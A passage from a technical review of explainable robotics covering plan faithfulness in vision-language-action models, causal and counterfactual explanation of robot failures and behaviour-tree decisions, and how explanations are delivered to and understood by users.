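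Wu and colleagues call a match between plan and outcome "embodied CoT faithfulness" (CoT is short for chain of thought), which is a different property from the one Foutter and colleagues define. If a policy ignored its plan and matched it by luck in one sequence out of five, a robot with ten independent samples and a perfect checker would still find a matching sequence 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Its behaviour would look faithful even though the plan had no influence on the movements the network generated.

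The plan would, however, influence the robot. If someone changed "soup" to "butter", the checker would reject the soup sequences until it found one that picked up the butter. The network alone would still be unfaithful, but when it is combined with the checker, the text helps decide what the arm does. This holds only for the step that the checker reads, and the checker does not test the reasons behind the plan.

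### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers are giving up written reasoning. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for controlling movement, since one written step may cover many short bursts of action. Their model instead produces up to two "continuous thoughts", lists of numbers that it never converts into words, and uses them as context for the next 16 actions. They cite several other 2026 models that reason in a similar hidden form.

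To make the thoughts useful beyond the network that produced them, training includes a second copy of the model, which changes its weights more slowly and has to predict the correct actions from the first model's thoughts. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar tasks, average success was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π₀.₅. When objects had moved, it was 39.3%, compared with 26.8%. On two real robots, average subtask success was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than π₀.₅'s. Removing the thoughts lowered success when objects had moved or goals had changed, so the reasoning is functional in Foutter and colleagues' sense.

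The robot's thoughts are much harder to read than text. Researchers compress them into two-dimensional plots to look for patterns. In one test, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to the right. The plotted path began like those from runs with the socks on the left and ended near those with the socks on the right. This suggests that the thoughts track the target, but interpreting the plot takes an expert. The network also still receives the image when it computes its actions so, as with text, the thoughts and the movement could be responding to the socks separately. A researcher could test this by copying the thoughts from a run with the socks on the left into one with the socks on the right and watching which way the arm reaches.

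## Causal and counterfactual explanation

A researcher can test whether a robot's reasoning guides its arm by replacing the reasoning and observing the arm. But when a robot returns without coffee, its owner can't replay the last five minutes with one thing changed to find out why. A program that computes causal explanations makes the change in a model instead, so the evidence for its answer comes from the model.

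### Computing an answer to "why A and not B?"

A structural causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes. Arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. Background variables, written U below, have causes outside the model.

Suppose the model of an invented kitchen robot has three variables. L is the kitchen light (1 for on, 0 for off), S is the detector's score for a cup, and A is the robot's next action. U is the amount by which dirt on the lens lowers the score:

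S = 0.5 + 0.3L − U

A = "grasp" if S ≥ 0.6, otherwise "go back"

One evening the light is off (L = 0), the score S is 0.4, and the robot goes back. Its owner asks why it went back instead of grasping the cup. The program first works out from L and S that the background variable U must have been 0.1. It then changes one variable and recomputes everything that depends on it. The do-operator from the previous section stands for such a change, so do(L = 1) sets the light to "on".

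| Change | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | Goes back |
| do(L = 1) | 0.7 | Grasps |
| do(S = 0.6) | 0.6 | Grasps |
| do(U = 0) | 0.5 | Goes back |

"I went back because the light was off. If it had been on, I would have grasped the cup" is a counterfactual explanation. It pairs a true reason with a change that would have led to B. Dirt on the lens also lowered the score, but cleaning the lens would not have been enough. On an evening with a dirtier lens (U = 0.3), turning on the light would not have been enough either, so the program has to work out the background conditions of the evening it is explaining before it changes anything.

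Forcing a value is different from observing it. In this robot's logs, every score of 0.6 or more comes from a kitchen with the light on, but do(S = 0.6) removes the arrow from L to S and leaves the light off (L = 0). A program that has learned only correlations can't make this distinction.

### A causal model learned in simulation

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, apply this idea to robot arms that drop things. In their first task, the robot must stack one five-centimetre cube on another. Six variables describe each attempt: the upper cube's offset in two horizontal directions, the height of the drop, the colours of the two cubes, and whether the upper cube stays on.

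They simulated 20,000 drops with random offsets, heights and colours. Because the values were random, no hidden factor could influence both an offset and the outcome, so any dependence between the two had to be causal. They then divided each offset into five intervals and the height into seven. An algorithm connected the variables based on statistical tests, drawing arrows to success from the offsets and the height but not from the colours. Finally, the program recorded how often the cube stayed on for each combination of intervals. The result is a causal Bayesian network, which gives probabilities instead of exact outcomes.

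After a failure, a breadth-first search looks for the combination nearest to the failed one that would probably have worked. It tries combinations one change away, then two, and stops at the first with a predicted success rate above 80%. In one example, the robot dropped a cube from 5 cm with an offset of 1.5 cm, and the cube had a 58% chance of staying on. Lowering the height by one interval raised that chance to 91%, so the explanation was "The upper cube was stacked too high."

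This is weaker than the calculation for the kitchen robot, because the network has no background variable for what was special about this drop. The network can show that cubes dropped from a lower height usually stay on, but not that this one would have. Most cubes dropped from the original position would have stayed on too, so something outside the network must have made this one different.

To test the network on real robots, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro ran 180 stacking trials each on a TIAGo and on a UR3 arm with a suction gripper. They compared predicted and observed success rates at 36 combinations of offset and height. Agreement was 71% for the TIAGo and 69% for the UR3, which they report as 70%. In a second task, the TIAGo dropped a tennis ball into a plate, a bowl or a glass, and agreement was 72%. For the cubes, they chose positions where they expected the simulation to be least realistic,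 which may have lowered agreement.

These percentages measure how well the network predicts success, not whether its explanations are right. A network can predict well and still give a wrong explanation. Real cubes began to fall at lower drop heights than simulated ones, at around 2 or 3.5 cm. In the example, the search recommended a height between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, so a real robot that followed the advice might well have failed again.

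### Faults that begin in an earlier action

A cube can stay in place when it is stacked and still cause the tower to fall two cubes later. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro address this in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022). They simulated 800,000 attempts to stack three cubes on a fourth, and trained one network on the offsets, heights and outcomes of all three steps. The robot can consult this network before it acts and move a cube that is likely to cause a failure.

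In one example, the robot placed each cube 1 cm too far along both horizontal directions. A network trained on single stacks detected no error in any placement, but on a real robot the tower fell at the third cube in all three trials. The larger network had predicted a 40% chance that the tower would stand, and an 88% chance if the first cube were closer to the centre. When the robot made this correction, the tower stood in all three trials.

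The first paper lacked a test like this one, in which someone changed the supposed cause in the real world and the outcome changed. The test shows that the first cube's position mattered, but not that it mattered more than the positions of the others. All three cubes had the same offset, and moving the second or third might also have saved the tower. The search may have returned the first cube only because it tried that cube's variables first.

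The longer history did not prevent more failures overall. In 40,000 simulated towers, corrections from the large network cut failures from 81% to 20%. Applying the single-stack network three times cut them to 18%, with a twentieth of the training data. The large network predicted failure for 97.9% of towers, including about nine in ten of those that would have stood. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro reasonably argue that an unnecessary correction does a robot little harm. The same bias is more of a problem in an explainer, because it could identify a fault in almost any tower.

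### A causal model built from a behaviour tree

The cube networks model what happens after the robot lets go of a cube, but not how its software chooses actions. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, by Love, Andriella and Alenyà, models those choices. Earlier programs could answer questions about behaviour trees without a causal model, but mostly by naming the branch that was running.

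The cup-grasping tree from the start of the report shows how the construction works. It is a sequence with two children, "Cup found?" and "Grasp cup". For every node, the program creates one variable for whether the node ran and another for what it returned. Action nodes get a third variable for the decision they made. The rules of behaviour trees determine the arrows. "Grasp cup" runs only if "Cup found?" succeeds, so an arrow leads from the result of the condition to the execution of the action. Arrows also lead from the results of both children to the result of the sequence.

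For each condition or action, an engineer lists the state variables it reads and those it can change. The engineer also adds a state model, which describes how these variables affect each other outside the tree, such as how the light affects the detector's score. If an action reads a variable and then changes it, the program creates a second copy of the variable for the later moment, which turns a feedback loop into a chain in time.

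While the robot runs, an episodic memory records every change to the state and the result of every node that runs. To answer a question, the program replays this record up to the relevant moment. It then tries every alternative value of every variable that could have influenced the decision, and keeps the changes that lead to B. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger groups up to a set limit.

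Love, Andriella and Alenyà illustrate this with a robot that runs memory exercises. It shows a sequence of symbols, the user tries to repeat it, and after a wrong answer the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence instead:

why(d = EndTask, d = RepeatSequence)

Here, d is the decision. The answer contains a reason (the user's frustration was 0.8) and a counterfactual (the robot would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or lower). The caregiver can then ask why frustration was 0.8, and the program can trace that variable back through earlier ticks of the tree.

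To test correctness, the researchers ran a simulation twice, changing one variable in the second run. They found where the robot's behaviour first differed, asked why, and checked whether the answers included the changed variable. With randomly generated trees, the change affected behaviour in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the search found the changed variable every time, in under 0.4 seconds. For the memory exercise, they built a tree of 33 nodes and changed the simulated user's frustration, attention, reactivity or memory. Behaviour differed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the search again found the changed variable every time.

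They gave the same information about the memory exercise to two language models, phi4 with 14 billion parameters and deepseek-r1 with 32 billion:

| Method | Found the changed variable | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | 0.52 s |
| phi4, asked for one reason | 6% | 2.3 s |
| phi4, asked for several reasons | 20% | 4.3 s |
| deepseek-r1, asked for one reason | 45% | 14.3 s |
| deepseek-r1, asked for several reasons | 53% | 23.8 s |

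The search's perfect score is unsurprising because it tries all the alternatives in a model whose rules match those of the simulation. It could have missed the changed variable only because of a programming error or intervals that were too coarse. The comparison also favours the search, which returned 9.7 explanations on average. Half of the prompts allowed the language models only one, so a language model could name a real cause and still get no credit.

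A second measure allows for this by counting as correct any reason that the causal search also found. By that measure, deepseek-r1 was right 59% of the time when asked for one reason, and phi4 only 4%. In 188 of its 190 usable answers to that prompt, phi4 cited variables that did not exist. Both models were therefore unreliable even by the fairer measure. However, they were small enough to run on one computer, and the researchers concede that a better-designed system of language models might do better.

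### Learned agents and automated vehicles

The decisions of a policy trained by reinforcement learning can't be read from a tree, so *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) models how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. Its action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. The researchers draw the arrows, and a program learns the model's functions by regression while the agent trains.

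The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. If someone asks why it built supply depots rather than barracks, the program traces the causal chain from each action to the agent's goals and reports where the two chains differ. Here the agent had one supply depot and the model put the best number at three, so the program gives the explanation that more supply depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

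Madumal and colleagues tested whether their model could predict the agent's next action. Its best accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II, between 69.7% and 86.0% in four simpler tasks, and only 56.9% on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. They attribute the last result to the robot's continuous actions, which their method can't handle accurately. Most real robots also have continuous actions.

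In one study, 120 participants watched clips of the game with or without explanations, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They got two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know". Those given causal explanations averaged 10.9 out of 16, compared with 9.0 for those given explanations that named only the relevant variables and 8.5 for those given none. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants given more detailed causal explanations averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than either baseline. No type of explanation had a significant effect on trust.

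The explanations helped people predict the agent, but they come from a model of the game, not from the network that chose the action. They assume the agent built supply depots to bring about the effects in the graph. If the network had simply learned to build depots at a certain point in the game, the explanation would sound just as good. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the same type of model.

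In traffic, even drawing the graph is difficult, because cars come and go and react to each other. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed graph with a simulator that predicts how a traffic scene might continue. Suppose an automated car changes lanes after another car cuts in and slows down. The paper's program, CEMA, rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change and simulates many possible continuations, in only some of which the car changes lanes.

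To explain the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares the two groups on each component r of the car's reward, such as travel time:

w = E[r | lane change] − E[r | no lane change]

To explain what prompted a lane change, CEMA trains a simple classifier to predict it from the behaviour of the other cars, then ranks the features of that behaviour by importance. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, the answer is that this shortens the journey. If the passenger then asks why it was faster, the answer is that the other car is slower and decelerating.

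Gyevnar and colleagues report that the selected causes agreed with expert explanations in a range of simulated scenarios, even with many other vehicles present. The selected causes were also robust to changes in the number of simulations or the accuracy of the predictions. On average, participants rated the explanations at least as highly as ones written by people, and the explanations increased their trust in automated vehicles.

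CEMA ranks causes by correlation across simulated scenes and does not use the do-operator to force a single feature. If two cars ahead always brake together in the simulations, its classifier may identify either as the cause, although the automated car responds only to the nearer one. Making one car brake without the other would show which one matters. Researchers also use causal methods to debug driving software, where identifying the wrong car as the cause could lead an engineer to inspect the wrong module.

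### Two faults that would each have been enough

In the kitchen example, the darkness passes what lawyers call the but-for test, because the robot would have grasped the cup but for the darkness. The test fails when an event has two causes that are each sufficient. Suppose a robot stops if either its bumper or its laser scanner detects an obstacle, and both do. The robot would still have stopped if only one had detected it, so by the but-for test, neither sensor's signal caused the stop.

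Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation for such cases. In the modified version, which *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) introduced, X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- X = x and φ both happened.
- There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, changing X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented φ.
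- No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test (*Mathematical Explanations*, 2024). The third keeps irrelevant additions out of the cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire (*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, 2014).

Under this definition, the two signals together caused the robot to stop, and each is part of the cause. Earlier versions counted each signal as a separate cause because they allowed W to take values it did not actually have. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains this with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started alone. The fire depends on the lightning if we suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match. The newer definition is more useful to an engineer because it shows that fixing one false alarm would not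 have kept the robot moving.

The behaviour-tree search can reach the same conclusion, since it tries pairs of changes when no single change works, but it stops as soon as it finds an answer. If the model has a variable for "emergency stop active", changing that variable alone would have kept the robot moving, so the search reports it and never tries the pair of signals. The explanation includes the two signals only if the person asks why the emergency stop was active.

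The problem is harder when the messages arrive at different times. Suppose the bumper's message arrived first and cut the motor's power, and the scanner's message arrived after the robot had stopped. Without the bumper's message, the scanner's would have stopped the robot. Halpern and Pearl discuss a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. They add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. For the robot, these variables record which message cut the power. If we hold "the scanner's message cut the power" at its actual value of "no", the robot would have kept moving without the bumper's message, so the bumper alone is the cause.

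The behaviour-tree search would get this case wrong because it tries only values that differ from the actual ones, so it can't keep a variable at its actual value. Applied to the same model, it would find an answer only by also removing the scanner's signal, and would therefore identify a message that arrived too late to have any effect as a cause. An accident investigator would need the full definition and a log of arrival times.

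Delays are a further complication. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), which defends a rival definition, discusses another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, in which heavy rain in April delays a forest fire from May to June. It would be odd to say that the rain caused the fire, but reasonable to say that it caused the fire to happen in June rather than May. Similarly, a slow localisation module might explain why a robot dropped a cup at ten o'clock and not a minute earlier, but not why it dropped the cup at all. A contrastive question makes clear which explanation the person wants.

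### Missing variables

Suppose the kitchen robot's logs record whether the television was on, but not whether the light was. Both are usually on when people are at home, so high detection scores correlate with the television being on. A model fitted to these logs might produce the explanation "If the television had been on, I would have found the cup," but the robot would still fail if the owner turned on only the television.

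Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro avoid this error within their simulation by choosing values at random, but they simulated dropping cubes without a robot, which left out any twist from the gripper's motors. If a twist knocked a real cube off, the only possible explanations would still be an offset or the height, because the search can't change anything else. The published algorithm also doesn't check whether the failed position was already predicted to succeed. A perfectly centred cube that fell because of a twist could therefore be described as "too low" merely because a slightly higher drop was also predicted to succeed.

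In the behaviour-tree method, gaps in the graph are more likely to leave out explanations than to produce false ones. If the engineer forgets to list a variable that an action can change, the graph lacks that arrow, and the method silently omits every explanation that depends on it. Settings inside a node's code are also easy to overlook. In the memory exercise, the search can change the user's frustration but not the limit of 0.7, unless someone has made the limit a variable. A caregiver may not care about the limit, but an engineer who thinks the robot gives up too easily would want to know about it.

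### Choosing among true answers

A complete model can instead produce too many explanations. For simulated users with no memory, the behaviour-tree search returned an average of 18.6 explanations per question, and as many as 37. All were true in the model, but some explanations of this kind are of little use. For example, the explanation for why a node ran may be that its parent ran.

Both search methods prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but more than one explanation can meet that criterion. The cube that was "stacked too high" would also have had a good chance of success if it had been closer to the centre. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro acknowledge that the order of the search decided which explanation the robot gave. The choice matters to the person who has to fix the robot, because the first explanation suggests lowering the arm and the second suggests recalibrating its position.

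CEMA does have a rule, based on research into how people select causes. It favours the features that correlate most strongly with the action across imagined alternatives. This should produce explanations that people find natural, but the strongest cause may be one that nobody present can change. Love, Andriella and Alenyà suggest keeping only changes that are plausible or that someone could act on. They have not yet tested such filters or any of their explanations with users.

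### Who supplies the graph

The main objection to causal explanation is that someone has to build a causal model first. Madumal and colleagues list this as a weakness of their approach. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro learned their graphs from data, but they chose the variables themselves, and in the tennis-ball task they had to set the direction of four arrows by hand. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) notes that A may be a cause of B in one model but not in another. A manufacturer that draws the graph for its own robot could therefore influence who gets the blame after an accident.

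A robot's architecture already contains much of the causal graph. The causal model for the memory exercise, for example, has 177 variables and 406 arrows. By the paper's counting rules, the structure of the 33-node tree accounts for at most 84 of the variables and 133 (about a third) of the arrows. Many of the other arrows follow from what each node reads and writes, which an engineer can look up in the code. The rest come from assumptions about people, such as how attention and confusion affect engagement, which can't be checked from any robot's software.

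The same reply applies beyond behaviour trees. In a ROS 2 robot, the list of topics shows which programs receive each other's messages, and so where the causal model's arrows between modules could go. The modules can also serve as the model's functions. Love, Andriella and Alenyà's program determines what a node would have done by rerunning it on changed inputs, and an engineer could do the same with a neural network. But rerunning a module is reliable only if the same inputs always produce the same output, which the behaviour-tree method assumes. This is hard to guarantee for a whole robot when messages arrive at irregular times.

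The architecture also leaves out causal links that run through the physical world, such as a turn blurring the camera image. CEMA gets these effects from a simulator, which someone also has to build and check. This adds little work for automated driving, since developers already have such simulators for planning. A home robot would need a comparable model of the people in the home, including what frustrates them.

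## Explanation through speech, displays and replay

When a caregiver asks why the memory-exercise robot ended a session, the search described in the previous section may return more than a dozen answers, all true in its model. Someone still has to decide which one to give the caregiver, when, and in what words. Sakai and Nagai hold that an explanation is ultimately the act of communication, not only its content. On that view, a correct answer in terms the listener doesn't know explains very little. Researchers working on speech, displays and replay mostly take the content as given and look for ways to communicate it. Their methods can communicate wrong content just as well, so what the user studies measured matters a great deal.

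### When people want an explanation

People want an explanation mainly when a robot does something they didn't expect. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) asked people about a robot that helps clean a kitchen, and found that the more an action surprised them, the more they wanted the robot to explain it. They preferred short answers that gave the intention behind the action and the relevant circumstances. Wachowiak and colleagues (2024) categorised the situations in which users demand an explanation, which include errors, uncertainty and suboptimal behaviour.

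The need for explanation is clearest when a robot fails. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 online participants watched a Baxter robot fail to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the participants didn't know that. The study used six versions of the failure, which differed in how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head. The researchers expected some versions to reveal more of the cause than others, but participants wanted an explanation in all six. The robot's movements mainly changed what people asked. They wanted to know why it had disobeyed if it shook its head and kept its arm still, and what it was trying to do if it kept moving its arm.

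The 1,893 questions that Wachowiak and colleagues published in October 2025 come from calmer situations. Each of the 100 participants watched four or five clips of household robots, about 35 seconds long on average, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They then wrote down what they would want to ask. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories, including these:

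| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | Which ingredients went into the salad |
| The robot's abilities | 12.6% | Whether it could work faster |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | Whether the food is safe to eat |
| Why | 9.8% | Why it bumped into the bed |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | Whether the dishes looked rinsed |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | What happens if it drops some clothes |
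| Technical details | 2.7% | How it sees objects |

Only 28% of the "why" questions named an alternative, which is about 53 questions, or less than 3% of the dataset. The causal programs in the previous section need questions in this form, "why A and not B?" Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a robot could often infer the missing B. For example, someone who asks why the robot packed an orange is probably thinking of the other fruit on the table.

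Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions. Questions about possible problems averaged 4.01 out of 5 and "why" questions 3.58. The difference is statistically significant, but no category averaged below 3.5, so the ratings don't justify neglecting "why" questions. The material probably also lowered the demand for reasons, because the clips came from public demonstrations in which robots mostly succeed, and only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure. What people had already seen also affected what they asked. Questions about task details made up 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, which show many of the details.

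Some of the explanations people expect from robots are difficult to give truthfully. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) categorized the explanations people expect from robots that differ in how human they look. Some refer to the robot's surroundings, such as an empty fridge, and others to feelings, such as being fed up with staying indoors. A robot's software can confirm that the fridge was empty, but it usually has no internal state that corresponds to being fed up.

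### Putting a route into words

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) worked on verbalisation, in which a program turns a robot's record of its route into a description at a chosen level of detail. Suppose the home robot logs its position several times a second on its way to the kitchen. The program matches the positions to named places on the map. It then has to choose between coordinates and room names, decide which stretch of the route to cover, and decide how much to include about it. The same invented trip could produce any of these descriptions:

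- "I went from the living room to the kitchen."
- "I went down the hallway, passed the bathroom, waited nine seconds and then entered the kitchen."
- "At x = 6.3, y = 4.0, my speed dropped from 0.6 to 0 metres per second for nine seconds."

The first would satisfy most owners, while the last would help an engineer who wants to know where the robot lost time. All three are accurate, but none gives the reason for the wait. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han and Norton, 2019) separates summarisation, which shortens the account of what a robot did, from explanation, which gives insight into why. People ask most about details of the task, so a good summary would still answer a large share of their questions.

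Explaining a failure involves the same choice of level. Han and Norton describe a robot that cannot pick up an object. Grasping consists of reaching, grabbing and pulling back the arm, and reaching depends on inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that would put the hand in the right place. If the calculation has no solution, reaching fails, and so do grabbing and the whole grasp. The robot would tell an expert that it found no valid inverse kinematics solution, and would tell a bystander "I could not reach the object." Han and Norton want the system to store these versions together, so that a listener can start with the simple one and ask for more.

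The simple version leaves out information the bystander might need. Someone who hears that the robot couldn't reach a cup will probably push the cup closer. This helps if the cup was too far away, but not if the robot's wrist couldn't match the angle of the handle. A better short answer would name what the listener can change, such as "Please turn the handle towards me."

### Questions a behaviour tree can answer

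A behaviour tree already contains the steps of a task in an order that people can follow, and Han and colleagues (2021) used such trees to answer a set list of questions. The principle is easy to see in a small invented tree. At the top is "Bring coffee", with the children "Go to kitchen", "Get cup" and "Return". "Get cup" has two children of its own, "Cup found?" and "Grasp cup". While the robot is grasping the cup, a program can answer questions by moving around the tree:

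| Question | Where the program looks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The node that is running | I am grasping the cup. |
| Why are you doing that? | Its parent | To get the cup. |
| What is your goal? | The top of the tree | To bring coffee. |
| How will you do it? | The children of the top node | I go to the kitchen, get the cup and return. |

If the task fails, the program follows the Failure results down to the lowest node that returned one. For the missing coffee, it would stop at "Cup found?" and report that the robot found no cup.

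These answers come from the tree that runs the robot, so they are faithful to the part of its decision-making that the tree covers. Here, a "why" question is a request for a purpose, whereas the causal search in the previous section looks for a change that would have led to another decision. People often want to know the purpose. Han and Norton cite a study in which adults significantly preferred explanations that gave a robot's goal to ones that gave its beliefs. But if a robot sent for coffee comes back without any, its goal doesn't explain why, and the owner needs to know which condition failed.

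The wording also depends on the names engineers gave the nodes. If someone extends "Get cup" so that the robot also empties the cup, the program will keep giving the old answer until someone changes the name. A template, a fixed sentence with gaps for these names, at least adds no other details. A language model can write more natural answers and handle questions nobody planned for, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it may invent details if it lacks the relevant logs. They cite an experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) that used a robot controlled by a behaviour tree to compare templated explanations with ones generated by a language model. Such a comparison should measure accuracy separately from how much people like the explanations, since a language model is likely to be better at pleasing people than at leaving out unsupported details.

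### Replay, projection and displays

A description in words requires the listener to imagine the scene. The robot can instead repeat its movements, but by then the scene may have changed. If it swerved round a box in the hallway and someone has since removed the box, the robot will swerve round empty floor in the replay, which looks even stranger than the original detour. Han and Yanco (2023) explained past behaviour by combining replay with projected graphics and speech. In this example, a projector on the robot could draw the outline of the box on the floor while the robot says, "There was a box here."

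For this to work, the robot has to play back its recorded path, because if it ran its navigation software again, it would plan a new path for the hallway as it is now and drive straight on. The projected outline must also come from the obstacle map the robot used at the time. If the robot had swerved because of a false laser reading, the outline would then show an obstacle where no box had stood. This would tell the owner that the robot had made a mistake, which the replay alone or a tidy spoken summary would not show.

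Displays can also show a plan before the robot carries it out. An augmented-reality headset could draw the robot's intended path on the floor, and a screen in an automated car could show an upcoming lane change together with the road users the car has detected. A passenger who sees a cyclist on the road but not on the screen can tell, without asking, that the car may not have detected the cyclist. The planned path alone would not reveal this, because it can look smooth even when the car has missed the cyclist.

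de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, put both kinds of information into virtual reality. Their interface shows what a robot's lidar, a laser distance scanner, perceives, and adds the output of explanation methods for a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning. The lidar points are a direct record of the robot's input. The explanation output is an estimate of which parts of the input mattered, so it has all the weaknesses of post-hoc methods. A headset makes both look equally solid.

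Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a review which found that augmented-reality interfaces in cars can increase trust, acceptance and driving safety. The review also called for research on long-term effects and on poor visibility and unreliable systems, when drivers would most need the display to be right.

A display can also show the robot's architecture. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency*, 81 online participants had up to half an hour to teach a simulated robot three regions of an apartment. They moved an avatar and typed commands, and the robot responded to the avatar only when the two were close enough. All participants first watched a video of more than eight minutes about the architecture. One of four groups also built the robot's behaviours in a visual programming tutorial before starting the task. A second group saw a live diagram during the task, with satisfied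 conditions in green and unmet ones in red. A third group got both the tutorial and the live diagram. The fourth got neither, but saw the diagram without the live information.

The gain in knowledge mentioned earlier came from programming the robot, and the paper reports no such gain from the live diagram. This is discouraging for displays, since the diagram showed which condition was delaying the robot. Knowing more about the robot was linked to succeeding at the task, but may not have caused it. The researchers tested knowledge after the task, so people may have learned about the robot by succeeding. Attentive people may also have done better at both.

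### Telling people only what they lack

A live diagram shows every user the same things, including much that they already know. Model reconciliation tries to find the few facts that a particular person is missing. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the notation from the start of the report, Π is the robot's own model of the task, Π_U is its estimate of the user's model, and π is the plan it follows. The program looks for the smallest set of changes ε that satisfies

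plan_U(Π_U + ε, τ_U) = π, where every change in ε makes Π_U agree with Π

The condition on the right rules out the robot's explanation that it bought a new cup because the old one was dirty. ε can't contain the dirt if Π doesn't.

Suppose the robot takes the hallway to the kitchen, which takes 40 seconds, but its owner expected it to go through the living room. The owner doesn't know that the living-room door is shut. The owner also doesn't know that someone has moved the dining table, which shortened the dining-room route from 50 to 30 seconds, or that the robot isn't allowed to drive there because the floor is wet.

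| What the owner knows | Living room | Dining room | Hallway | Route the owner expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 20 s | 50 s | 40 s | Living room |
| Door shut | Blocked | 50 s | 40 s | Hallway |
| Door shut, table moved | Blocked | 30 s | 40 s | Dining room |
| Door shut, floor wet | Blocked | Not allowed | 40 s | Hallway |
| All three | Blocked | Not allowed | 40 s | Hallway |

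The smallest explanation is "The living-room door is shut." It is true, and it makes the hallway the best route in the owner's model. But if the owner then notices that the table has moved, the robot's choice looks wrong again. Adding the wet floor makes the explanation longer, but the owner will then expect the robot to take the hallway whether or not they learn about the table. A robot that meets its owner once can give the short explanation, while one that shares a home with its owner for years has more reason to give the longer one.

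All of this depends on Π_U, and the robot can only guess what its owner believes. If it wrongly assumes that the owner knows about the door, the smallest ε is empty and the robot says nothing, leaving the owner puzzled. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, address this with a memory of what each user already knows, so that later explanations can be shorter and refer back to familiar concepts. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) presents a robot that gives one of four levels of explanation when its state differs from what the person thinks it is. Both approaches need evidence about the person, and although the robot can easily record what it has told someone, it can't easily record whether they listened and understood.

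The two models also need a common vocabulary. A planner may represent an underwater survey as a list of coordinates, while the operator thinks about areas and the order in which to visit them. *Bridging the human agent representation gap for decision making* (2025) automatically adds concepts of space and time to the vehicle's model. In a qualitative user study, users could use these concepts in their questions, and the vehicle could use them in its answers.

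Model reconciliation assumes that the robot computes its plan from a model Π, a list of facts and costs. A vision-language-action model contains no such list. A program could build one to fit the network's behaviour and reconcile the owner's beliefs with it, but the explanation would then describe the fitted list rather than the network.

### Feeling informed and being informed

An explanation interface can make people more confident or satisfied without giving them a true account of the robot. Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls understanding objective if researchers test it with a task, such as predicting what a system will do, and subjective if people rate it themselves in a questionnaire. The two don't always agree. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) attributes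 this to illusory confidence, in which people believe they understand a model better than they do.

Robotics has enough studies of this kind for a systematic review of its own, Gebelli, Pramanick and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*. The studies in this section and the two before it that involved explanations for people measured quite different things:

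| Study | Opinions collected | Understanding tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* | Whether the robot should explain, and what | No |
| *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* | Surprise, wish for an explanation, preferred content | No |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Questions and their importance | No |
| Gyevnar and colleagues (automated car) | Quality of explanations, trust | No |
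| Madumal and colleagues (strategy game) | Trust | Predicting the agent's next action |
| *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* | Likeability, perceived intelligence, usability | Questions about the architecture, success at the task |

The opinion studies are good evidence of what people want from a robot, which is what most of them were designed to measure. They can't show that giving people what they want will help them understand the robot better.

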